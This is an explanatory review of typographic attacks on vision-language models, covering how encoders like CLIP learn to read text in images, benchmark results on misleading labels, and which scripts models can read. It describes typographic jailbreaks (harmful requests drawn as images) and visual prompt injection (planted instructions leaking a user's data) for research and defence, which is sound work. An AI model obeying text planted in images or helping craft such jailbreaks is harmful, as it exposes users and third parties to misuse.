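# Typographic attacks on vision-language models and the scripts their vision encoders can read

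## What a typographic attack is and how a vision-language model processes an image

A typographic attack is an attempt to mislead or misuse an AI model by putting readable words into an image. It targets vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and typed text as input and answer in text. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a clock is photographed beside a sticky note with "taxi" written on it. A model may correctly choose "clock" over "taxi" when the note is blank but switch to "taxi" once the word is there, even though the clock is equally visible in both photographs.

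Attackers can also fool image models with adversarial noise, tiny pixel changes that people do not notice. Computing this noise usually requires access to the model's internal parameters, whereas a typographic attack requires only a pen or a program that can draw text on a picture. People can read the words, and the attack depends on the model reading them too, so the writing system matters. A model that cannot recognize Bengali letters will not follow a Bengali instruction in a picture, whether harmful or harmless.

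*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, traces this weakness to 2021 work on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP would name an object after the handwritten label stuck to it. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed the problem in commercial and open-source VLMs. These newer models also follow instructions, so an attacker can use words in a picture to do more than cause mislabelling.

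### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), the research model LLaVA made this arrangement standard in 2023, and model families such as InternVL and Alibaba's Qwen-VL adopted it.

The model cuts the photograph of the clock into a grid of small square patches, and its vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vectors for the sticky note can come to reflect a whole word and not just isolated pen strokes. Developers usually start from an existing encoder, such as CLIP or Google's SigLIP, rather than train one from scratch. These encoders learned from pairs of images and captions to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption. Telling letters apart requires fine spatial detail, but *From Pixels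 to Words* argues that this kind of training discards such detail in favour of a scene's overall meaning.

The connector, which some papers call a projector or merger, is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model expects. It often compresses them as well. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a multimodal model, the connector merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels reaches the language model as 196 vectors. These figures imply that the encoder started with 784 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and that each merged vector represents a square 32 pixels wide, which can hold several letters of small print.

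The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-by-two merging in a widely used open model. The default vision encoder has roughly 400 million parameters, far fewer than the 235 billion in the family's largest language model. Qwen3-VL also has a second route for visual detail. It takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model.

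What the language model finally receives is one sequence of vectors. Some come from the image and some from the typed prompt, which the model splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up in a table of vectors. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the image vectors simply take their place in the context like those of any other token. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, express this as a product of probabilities:

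$$P(y \mid i, t) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} P(y_k \mid i, t, y_{<k})$$

Here *i* is the image, *t* the typed prompt, *y* the answer and *y<sub>k</sub>* its *k*-th token. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The formula does not distinguish scenery in the image from instructions.

The pipeline doesn't have to transcribe the text in an image. The letters on the note become the typed characters t, a, x, i only if the model writes them in its answer. If the encoder gives two different words the same vectors, no later part of the pipeline can distinguish them, however good the language model is. Typed text skips the encoder, so a model can be fluent in a language when it is typed but barely able to read the same sentence in an image.

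Some models depart from the standard design. In MOSS-VL, image vectors never join the text sequence, and the language model accesses them through 12 additional layers spread among its 36 ordinary ones (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). Some recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single linear projection, and Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, does so through a small four-layer network. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, examined Gemma-4 12B and the smaller version of Inkling and concluded that their early layers act as an encoder. We can still ask what such a model's "encoder" can read, though it is harder to tell where that encoder ends.

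### Where safety training and filters act

A pretrained language model continues any text it is given, harmful or not. Developers then train it further to reduce harmful output, usually with two techniques that the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Both techniques change the model's parameters before anyone uses it.

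A refusal is therefore ordinary model output. Safety training makes "I can't help with that" the likely continuation of certain requests, and no separate component looks up a rule. When a request is drawn in an image, the safety-trained language model can respond only to what the encoder and connector pass on.

Filters are separate programs that run around the model. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many filters are language models that classify text as harmful or acceptable. NIST regards them as a useful extra layer, but warns that attackers can target them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. An input filter that receives only the typed prompt will miss harmful content in an image, but an output filter still checks the answer. An outside tester of a commercial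 service often cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request.

### Three attacks that use the same channel

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), a paper on defences, groups several quite different attacks under the word "typographic". They all rely on a model being influenced by words in an image, but they differ in who writes the words and who is harmed.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Who bears the harm | What counts as success |
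|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Anyone who can place words in the scene or the image file | Whoever relies on the answer | The model gives the written word as its answer and gets the object wrong |
| Typographic jailbreak | The user | Usually other people, sometimes the user | The model gives an answer it should refuse |
| Visual prompt injection | A third party | Usually the user | The model follows the planted instruction |

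The sticky note on the clock is a false label for the scene, not an instruction to the model. An error caused by such a label matters little in a photo album but more in a car, and the attack words that Westerhoff and colleagues wrote on their notes include "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Experimenters can score the attacks easily because they know the right answer in advance. For a model like CLIP, they check which of two labels lies closer to the image; for a VLM, they can ask a multiple-choice question.

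In a typographic jailbreak, the user renders a harmful request as an image and types an innocuous sentence that points the model to it. Lu and colleagues cite FigStep as an example. NIST classes all jailbreaks as attempts to enable misuse, since the attacker is the system's user and is trying to get around the developer's restrictions. The victim is typically someone outside the conversation, but the safety benchmark that Malik and colleagues use also covers self-harm and eating disorders, where the user may be the one at risk.

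In visual prompt injection, by contrast, the user has done nothing wrong. NIST's broader term is indirect prompt injection, which requires the attacker to control something the model will process later, such as a web page or a document. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page, where hidden instructions make the model leak the user's private conversation. The injection is visual if the attacker puts those instructions in a picture on the page. NIST attributes the underlying fault to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that it should only have stored.

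The desired behaviour also differs. A model should decline a jailbreak, but when it encounters an injection it should usually ignore the planted text and continue the user's task. Refusing in that case can mean that the attacker has at least interrupted the task.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) uses "typographic prompt injection" for tests in which the experimenters themselves submit harmful requests as images. By the definitions above, that is a jailbreak, since no third party is involved. The image alone often does not determine which term applies, because the same file is a jailbreak when a user uploads it to get a forbidden answer and an injection when a third party places it where someone else's model will process it.

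### Script is not the same as language

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. A language can have more than one script, although people often treat script as a property of the language, which causes no problems for English. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) uses Punjabi as a test case because it is written in three scripts. About 50 million people in Indian Punjab use Gurmukhi, an Indic script. Some 60 million in Pakistan use Shahmukhi, a cursive Perso-Arabic script. About 15 million more, mostly in the diaspora and online, use Latin letters. The same Punjabi sentence looks almost completely different in each script. Serbian (Cyrillic and Latin) and Kurdish (Arabic, Latin and Cyrillic) are also written in more than one script.

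One script can also serve many languages. Malik and colleagues test twelve languages, five of which (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Turkish) use the Latin alphabet with a few additional marks. Arabic and Urdu share most of their letters. Russian, Hindi, Bengali, Chinese and Japanese each use a writing system that no other language in the set uses in the same form.

In a VLM, recognising the script is mainly the encoder's task, and understanding the language is mainly the language model's. A model might fail on Turkish text in an image because it knows little Turkish, even though it reads the alphabet well. It might fail on Urdu for the same reason, or because information about the letters never reached the language model, or for both reasons. Malik and colleagues therefore present each harmful request both as typed text with a plain black image and as writing in an image. The typed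 version tests whether the model understands the language without requiring it to read anything from pixels. If a model handles the typed version but not the one in the image, the problem is probably on the visual side, although the comparison alone cannot show whether the encoder or the connector is responsible.

### Attack success rate, refusal rate and the judge

Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak test in two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR), or unsafe response rate, is the share of attempts that get the response the attacker wants. The refusal rate is the share of attempts that the model explicitly declines. For *N* attempts:

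$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers}}{N} \qquad \text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{N}$$

The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 1, because some responses neither help the attacker nor refuse the request. For example, a model can describe a landscape that is not in the image, repeat a phrase until it reaches its output limit, or comment on the font.

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful images and each produce 5 unsafe answers, giving both an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. The first model refuses the other 95 requests, while the second refuses 10 and gives irrelevant replies to 85. The second model's results show very little about what it would do if it understood the requests. Malik and colleagues call this pattern safety-by-failure. The ASR can't reveal it without the refusal rate, and even the two rates together don't explain why the remaining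 replies were irrelevant.

*Reading Between the Pixels* defines the modality gap as the ASR for requests shown as images minus the ASR for the same requests typed as text. A positive gap means that the requests succeed more often as images. A negative gap means that they succeed more often as text, which also happens when the model cannot read the images. A low ASR is ambiguous in the same way.

With thousands of replies in a dozen languages, researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to decide which replies are unsafe. The judge receives each reply with a set of criteria and returns a verdict. *Reading Between the Pixels* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for this. Malik and colleagues use the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano and the criteria of an existing English benchmark, with one change: the judge also marks repetitive or meaningless text as safe, even when it contains no refusal. This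 is defensible because meaningless text can't help anyone commit a crime, but it means that "safe" replies in such a study include both refusals and replies from models that didn't understand the request.

Judges also make mistakes, probably more in some languages than in others. Malik and colleagues had speakers of each language check the translated requests, but they acknowledge that the judge's standards may shift with language and culture, and that human evaluation would make the results more reliable. A judge with weak Urdu could miss the harm in an Urdu answer, which would lower the measured ASR in a language where the tested model may also be weak.

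## How the vision encoder reads letters and why a written word can outweigh the picture

The word "taxi" on a sticky note can mislead a model only if its vision encoder can read. OpenAI's CLIP learned to read as a side effect of training to match images with captions, because many images on the web contain words that their captions repeat.

### How CLIP learned to read

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Earlier researchers had trained networks to predict the words of a caption, title or hashtag from an image, and found that the networks learned useful visual features. CLIP instead matches whole captions to images. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) report in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* that CLIP was trained on 400 million noisy image-text pairs.

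CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a vector of length 1. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. For every image *i* and caption *j* in the batch, CLIP computes the cosine similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>*, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce a loss, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) and *DiffCLIP* (2025) both set out in notation close to this:

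$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that image *i* is matched to its own caption rather than to another in the batch. The second is the probability that caption *i* is matched to its own image. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it makes slight differences in similarity matter more. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption and away from the other captions.

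The formula doesn't specify how the encoder should tell captions apart. If a caption repeats the title shown on a book cover, the letters are an excellent clue to the right caption, possibly better than the artwork. Lin and colleagues call such captions "parrot captions" and measured how common they are by running a text detector over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. The detector found text in 54.6% of the images, and in about 61% of those, at least one word also appeared in the caption. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words were visible in the image, or 30% when near-matches were counted to allow for the detector's spelling mistakes.

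The researchers also tested how much OpenAI's CLIP relies on the words in an image. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions, which fell to 0.297 when the text was painted over. Painting over the areas where other images had text lowered the average only to 0.326, so most of the loss came from the missing words rather than from damage to the picture.

This dependence can pass from one model to the next. LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. A caption that repeats the words in its image is more likely to pass this filter, so the filter raises the share of such captions in the data used to train later encoders.

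The strongest evidence that CLIP learns to read from its training data comes from models that Lin and colleagues trained. Models trained only on images containing text were the best at matching pictures of words to the same words typed, but poor at recognising objects. With 12 million image-caption pairs, one such model scored 12.9% on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, while the same design trained on text-free images scored 37.0%. They then trained a larger model on 107 million pairs in which a text detector had found no text in the images. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the same word typed was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It also scored lower on ImageNet (52.6% against 63.3%), though it had only about a quarter as much training data.

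However, developers who want a model to read signs and documents can't simply remove images with text from its training data. Lin and colleagues pretrained another vision-language model, BLIP, on three million image-caption pairs and tested it on questions about writing in photographs. It answered 19.1% of the questions correctly when the training images contained text and 13.7% when they didn't.

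CLIP models also learn to read late in training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) saved 32 checkpoints from each of several CLIP training runs and tested each checkpoint on matching a picture of a written caption to the typed caption. Object recognition improved steadily from the start, but success on the reading test stayed low and then rose abruptly after about 200 million training examples, whether the run lasted 256 million examples or 1.28 billion. Around the same point, the models began to place a typed caption closer to a picture of its words than to a picture of the scene it described. The threshold probably depends on the data, since Lin and colleagues got strong text matching from subsets of only a few million pairs when they selected images dominated by text.

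### How a written label changes the match

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user supplies candidate captions and picks the one with the highest similarity to the photograph. Suppose the captions are "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and the temperature is 0.01. The similarities below are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them using the first fraction in the formula.

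| Photograph | Similarity to "clock" | Similarity to "taxi" | Probability of "taxi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock beside a blank note | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| Clock beside a note reading "taxi" | 0.24 | 0.26 | 88% |

In the first row, "clock" leads by 0.06, which the temperature turns into odds of e<sup>6</sup>, about 400 to 1. In the second row, "taxi" leads by only 0.02, which still gives odds of e<sup>2</sup>, about 7 to 1. The similarity to "clock" falls a little in the example because CLIP represents the whole photograph as a single vector of fixed length, and turning that vector towards "taxi" can turn it away from "clock".

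These numbers are realistic in scale. Westerhoff and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a photograph of a clock, which an encoder scores as 87.6% "taxi" and 12.4% "clock". In Lin and colleagues' erasure test, erasing the words lowered the average similarity by about 0.03 more than random erasure did. At a temperature of 0.01, a 0.03 shift in similarity multiplies the odds of one caption over another by about 20.

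In this example, CLIP has to choose between two captions, and neither describes a clock with a note beside it. A wrong choice shows that the word influenced the choice more than the clock did, but the encoder may still have registered the clock.

### The 2021 discovery

OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem soon after building CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons, the small computing units inside the network, to see which images activated each one. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". They called such units multimodal neurons because they respond to a concept both as a picture and as text. The paper's contribution notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read and with proposing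 research on typographic attacks.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it, and a dog as a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza". Dollar signs drawn over a poodle activated a neuron associated with finance, and CLIP then classified the dog as a piggy bank. The experiments used one fairly small version of CLIP with an older network design, so they showed that the effect existed but not how common it was among encoders.

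### SCAM: the same test on 99 encoders

The SCAM dataset, the source of the clock photograph, was built to answer that question.

Nine contributors photographed household objects, shop goods and traffic infrastructure, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Westerhoff and colleagues then made two more versions of every photograph, one with the handwriting painted over to match the note and one with the word added back in a digital font. Only the writing differs between versions, so any change in accuracy must come from it.

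Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 points with digital ones. For one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, which the LLaVA models in the study also use, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, but this encoder chose the written word about twice as often as the object.

Larger encoders were no safer than small ones, and training data mattered much more than size. Ten encoders with the same design but different training data scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. One trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while another trained on data filtered using OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' account that such filters favour captions that repeat words visible in the image.

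Seven of the weakest encoders in the study, each trained on about 128 million examples, scored 88% to 91% on the blank notes and stayed within two points of that when the words were present. Park and colleagues found that encoders start to read at about 200 million examples, so these may not have learned to yet. This may be an early case of a model resisting an attack because it cannot read the words, though the two studies used different encoder designs.

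Among encoders that can read, a better reader is not necessarily more vulnerable to typographic attacks. Lin and colleagues found that an encoder trained on LAION-2B gave drawn words a higher similarity to their typed forms than OpenAI's CLIP did. Yet in SCAM, the LAION-2B version of one small encoder resisted the handwritten notes better, scoring 74.7% to the OpenAI version's 60.8%. The outcome depends on how much weight the encoder gives the word relative to the object, which a test of reading alone doesn't measure.

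Full VLMs ranged from almost as vulnerable as their encoders to nearly immune. LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model fell from 98.9% to 58.0%, while the 34-billion version, with the same encoder, fell only to 84.9%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 52.0% at 12 billion parameters and 81.7% at 27 billion. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion LLaVA. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost less than three points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about eight, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

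A larger language model can help because it receives many vectors from the image, whereas CLIP has to represent the whole image in one. Some vectors can represent the clock and others the word, and the language model can use the question to select the relevant ones.

Westerhoff and colleagues tried to improve LLaVA by replacing its encoder with one that had scored 74.8% on the handwritten notes, compared with 33.9% for the original encoder. LLaVA's own score fell from 54.7% to 45.5%. Its accuracy on the blank notes fell too, so the loss caused by the writing was about the same in both versions, at 44 and 42 points. The experiment used one small language model and no tuning, but it shows that an encoder's score alone does not reliably predict the robustness of a VLM that uses it.

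### Word shapes and word meanings

An encoder could match the word "taxi" to a caption by representing what the word means, or merely by linking a pattern of strokes to captions that contain the same word. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) distinguished these possibilities using synonyms, which look different but mean the same ("sofa" and "couch"), and paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning ("desert" and "dessert"). An encoder that represents meaning should place synonyms close together, while one that represents shape should place paronyms close together.

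Wang and Ma followed these words through the encoder and measured intrinsic dimension at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the vectors vary. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In later layers, intrinsic dimension fell and the encoder separated words by meaning more accurately, but mostly because it could better tell their spellings apart. Meaning became clearly distinct only in the final block. They describe the encoder as treating words more like visual textures than language until that point, and report that training the final block further makes the encoder more resistant to typographic attacks.

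Park and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. Their trained encoders matched a picture of a written caption to the typed caption more than 70% of the time. The encoders matched the pictured caption to a picture of the scene it described, which requires some grasp of the content, about 10% of the time, or 20% for a larger encoder. The training objective may explain part of that difference, because it compares images with texts but never images with each other.

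The multimodal neurons suggest the opposite, since they respond to both dollar signs and a piggy bank, which share no spelling. Both findings can hold if the encoder forms links based on meaning mainly near its output. The difference may not matter much for an attack. CLIP can mistake the clock for a taxi if it has learned that the letter shapes in "taxi" go with captions containing that word. In a VLM, the language model has already learned what a taxi is, so the encoder only has to pass on enough of the word's shape to distinguish it from other words.

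### How much accuracy models lose when text becomes pixels

Whether those shapes survive depends on how legible the writing is. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared how more than 30 VLMs handled 1,500 harmless questions, each presented as typed text and as an image of the same text. Most of the questions are multiple-choice. A thousand come with a separate picture to examine, and the other 500 test knowledge alone. The researchers checked the images of text for missing characters and damaged formulas before comparing the models.

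| Model | Typed question | Question as image | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

Liu and colleagues also call this loss a modality gap, although it concerns correct answers rather than successful attacks. Neither size nor skill with typed questions predicts it. MiMo-VL, with seven billion parameters, loses almost nothing, while the far larger InternVL3.5 loses nearly 14 points. *From Pixels to Words*, which criticised CLIP-style training for discarding fine detail, introduced NEO-9B, a model with no separately pretrained encoder. Its score falls close to the 26% expected from random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so removing that encoder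 evidently doesn't guarantee good reading. Liu and colleagues suspect that NEO was trained on too little text in image form.

The loss also depends on the task. Ovis2.5-9B lost one point on questions about what a picture shows, nine on reasoning and almost 16 on questions that combine a picture with specialist knowledge. Across 18 models, the average loss was 10.5 points when a separate picture accompanied the question and 15.2 when there was none. A picture can help a model guess what a half-read question is about, while without one a single misread word or number may lead to a wrong answer.

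To find out how much of the loss comes from misreading, Liu and colleagues had separate OCR programs transcribe the images and gave the transcripts to the models as typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on the original typed questions and 52.3% on the images. It scored 56.0% with transcripts from a strong OCR program, but only 33.2% with transcripts from Tesseract, an older one. The three-point shortfall with the stronger program more likely reflects errors and formatting lost in transcription, since a perfect transcript would be identical to the typed question. It therefore doesn't show that something beyond recognition is wrong, as Liu and colleagues conclude. Better reading recovers at least half of the loss for this model and about three-quarters for InternVL3.5-8B.

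### Size, style, layout and resolution

Clean rendering can also recover most of the accuracy lost when a model reads text from an image. On MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% with typed questions. When the questions appeared as images at a modest type size, it scored 68.5% in a plain font and 64.5% in one that imitates brush handwriting. With larger type, it scored between 72% and 75% in both fonts. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.1% with typed questions and between 88% and 91% with images, whatever the type size. GLM-4.1V-9B lost about three points overall. It lost nearly eight with very small print and nine with the handwritten font, but almost none with large or standard type.

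Bigger letters help only up to a point. At the largest size tested, scores levelled off or fell because lines broke more often and each part of the image held less text. Changing the width and margins moved Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VISTA-Bench between 50.1% and 52.6%, a small range compared with the seven points it lost when text was shown as an image instead of typed.

The same factors affect false labels in photographs. In SCAM, average accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches were also generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches preserve more of each letter. But Lin and colleagues found that even small words could dominate the match between a web image and its caption.

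An attack needs text that the model can read, but legible text does not guarantee that the attack will work. If a model ignores a harmful request in tiny or distorted letters, it may only have failed to read them (safety-by-failure). The experimenter can check for this by asking the model to read a harmless sentence drawn the same way. This check matters more when the script was rare in the encoder's training data.

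Experimenters also can't rely on their own eyes to judge what a model can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two English phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten volunteers could read both. The researchers then asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, to transcribe the images at two resolutions. The table counts only phrases transcribed without error.

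| Image size | Reader | Outlined phrase | Shaded phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | People | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | People | 0% | 98.7% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Models | 0% | 93.7–100% |

At the higher resolution, the models read the outlines and almost never the shading. Shrinking the image blurred away the thin outlines, and the same models then read the shading about as well as people did.

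Telling the models about the second phrase and how to look for it barely helped. Several produced a second phrase more often, but it was usually unrelated to the one in the image. Sometimes they got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible guesses, which suggests that a little information about the shading reached the language model.

İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models prioritize sharp edges when sharp and soft letters overlap. Their experiment can't confirm this because they never showed the models either layer alone, and the models might fail to read the shaded letters at 512 pixels even without the outlines. The images used only English and a single typeface style, so the result may not carry over to the stamps and watermarks they mention as everyday examples of overlapping text. The experiment does show that a person and a model can read different words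 in the same image, and that resizing the image can change which words the model reads.

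## Which scripts vision-language models can read

Almost all the reading tests described so far used English. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, covers 172 scripts, but OCR benchmarks have concentrated on Latin, Chinese and a few others. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 158 scripts.

### How GlotOCR Bench works

The benchmark uses real sentences, mostly 30 to 100 characters long, from a collection covering more than 2,100 combinations of language and script. For rarer scripts, it also includes text from sources such as Wikisource and Wiktionary. It has 4,000 sentences in Latin script, 400 each in Cyrillic, Chinese characters, Devanagari and Arabic, and at most 100 in every other script.

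Rare scripts are hard to draw correctly because a font that nominally supports a script may lack some of its characters. For each sentence, the researchers' program picked a font at random from those that contained every character and drew them all successfully. The researchers also inspected ten images per script by eye and compared the rarest scripts with Unicode's charts character by character. Latin had 1,907 font families, while the typical rare script had one. Each sentence appears both as a clean image and in a version that imitates an aged document. Scripts that normally run vertically, such as Mongolian, are drawn horizontally here, so their scores are less informative.

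The 14 models include general-purpose VLMs, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1, and models specialised in OCR, such as dots.ocr. Each model had to transcribe the text in the image, and the researchers calculated its character error rate (CER):

$$\text{CER} = \min\left(1, \frac{S + D + I}{N}\right)$$

*N* is the number of characters in the correct text, *S* is the number the model got wrong, *D* is the number it left out, and *I* is the number it added. The measure excludes spaces. To avoid penalising harmless differences, the researchers scored four versions of each answer, including one in reverse order and one without accents and similar marks, and kept the lowest error rate.

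A transcription counts as near-perfect if its CER is 5% or less, which allows up to three wrong characters in a 60-character sentence. A reader might still understand the sentence with four wrong characters, so a low share of near-perfect transcriptions doesn't prove that a model missed the meaning.

### Good results in about twenty scripts

Kargaran and colleagues grouped the scripts by how common they are on the web. On average, the models transcribed 87.6% of sentences in Latin script near-perfectly. The average was 60.0% for nine mid-resource scripts (Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Chinese characters, Japanese, Korean Hangul, Greek, Hebrew and Thai) and 2.3% for the other 148. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dots.ocr and its successor dots.mocr tied for the best result on those 148 scripts, with 7.7%.

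The 7.7% is an average of very unequal scores. Gemini got no sentence near-perfect in 130 of the 148 scripts, so its whole score comes from the other 18. It transcribed 99% of Tamil sentences near-perfectly, 98% of Gujarati and 97% of Armenian. Across all three groups of scripts, it transcribed more than half the sentences near-perfectly in 22 scripts. Kargaran and colleagues describe a threshold, where models have seen either enough of a script or too little. But Gemini's scores for Burmese (32%), Khmer (28%) and Tibetan (19%) suggest that some scripts fall in between.

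The table shows the share of near-perfect transcriptions in Latin and three other scripts. The last row averages all 14 models.

| Model | Latin | Devanagari | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 93.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 90.2% | 63.2% | 73.0% |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3% | 79.8% | 38.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 70.8% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 39.5% | 27.0% |
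| LightOnOCR-2 | 89.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 79.8% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Average of 14 models | 87.6% | 58.8% | 34.6% | 32.4% |

Bengali is in the lowest group, but the models read it nearly as well as Arabic. The Arabic score covers many languages that share the script, and accuracy varied widely among them. For all three non-Latin scripts, most models nearly always answered in the right script, so they typically recognised the script but misread its letters.

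The paper's tests don't fully support its claim that even the strongest frontier models fail beyond thirty scripts. The two proprietary models it tested were GPT-4.1, which was already old, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

Tests on clean images can also overstate how well a model reads. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) tested ten systems on 100 cleanly drawn Hindi sentences and 300 scans of old printed text. All ten scored between 91 and 98 on the clean images using chrF++, which measures overlap with the correct text from 0 to 100. On the scans, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86, Claude Opus 4.7 82, Qwen3-VL-8B 75 and GPT-5.5 only 58. EasyOCR, a conventional OCR program, also fell to 58, so a safety filter built on such a program could share the model's weakness. However, the scans contain single words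 and short phrases in Sanskrit, so the two sets differ in language and text length as well as image quality.

### Writing the wrong script

Models rarely leave the answer blank when they can't read a script. Averaged over all the scripts, the 14 models answered in the correct script 12.5% of the time and in a different script 68.4% of the time. They produced unclassifiable output, such as loops of digits, in 13.1% of cases and wrote nothing in 6.0%. The exception was dots.ocr, which left 42.1% of its answers blank.

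Gujarati shows how models substitute one script for another. Its letters resemble Devanagari letters without the line along the top, and Devanagari is much more common on the web. Qwen3-VL-8B used Gujarati script for only 46% of the Gujarati images and usually used Devanagari for the rest. Models similarly turned Syriac into Arabic, Coptic into Greek and the Newa script of Nepal into Devanagari. Most substitutions were into Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, and some have no obvious visual basis.

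The result can look like fluent text, and a user who reads neither script may not notice the error. If the image contained a harmful request, the model would neither answer nor refuse it.

Telling a model which script it is looking at usually doesn't help it read the text. Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Its performance didn't change on 125 of 149 scripts, improved on 21 and got worse on three, for an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. It gained more than 20 points on Chinese characters, probably because the hint narrowed thousands of candidates to a few dozen.

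### Familiar scripts in unfamiliar shapes

Models can fail to read even a well-covered script when its shapes change. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and joined parts of different characters. They also overlaid the two halves of 100 English words. Native readers identified every item. No model identified more than about 5% of the idioms or 20% of the English words, and explaining how the images worked helped only a little.

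The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer current but handled both Chinese and English well, so too little exposure to either language can't explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models don't recognize the parts of a character the way people do, but their experiment doesn't test this directly.

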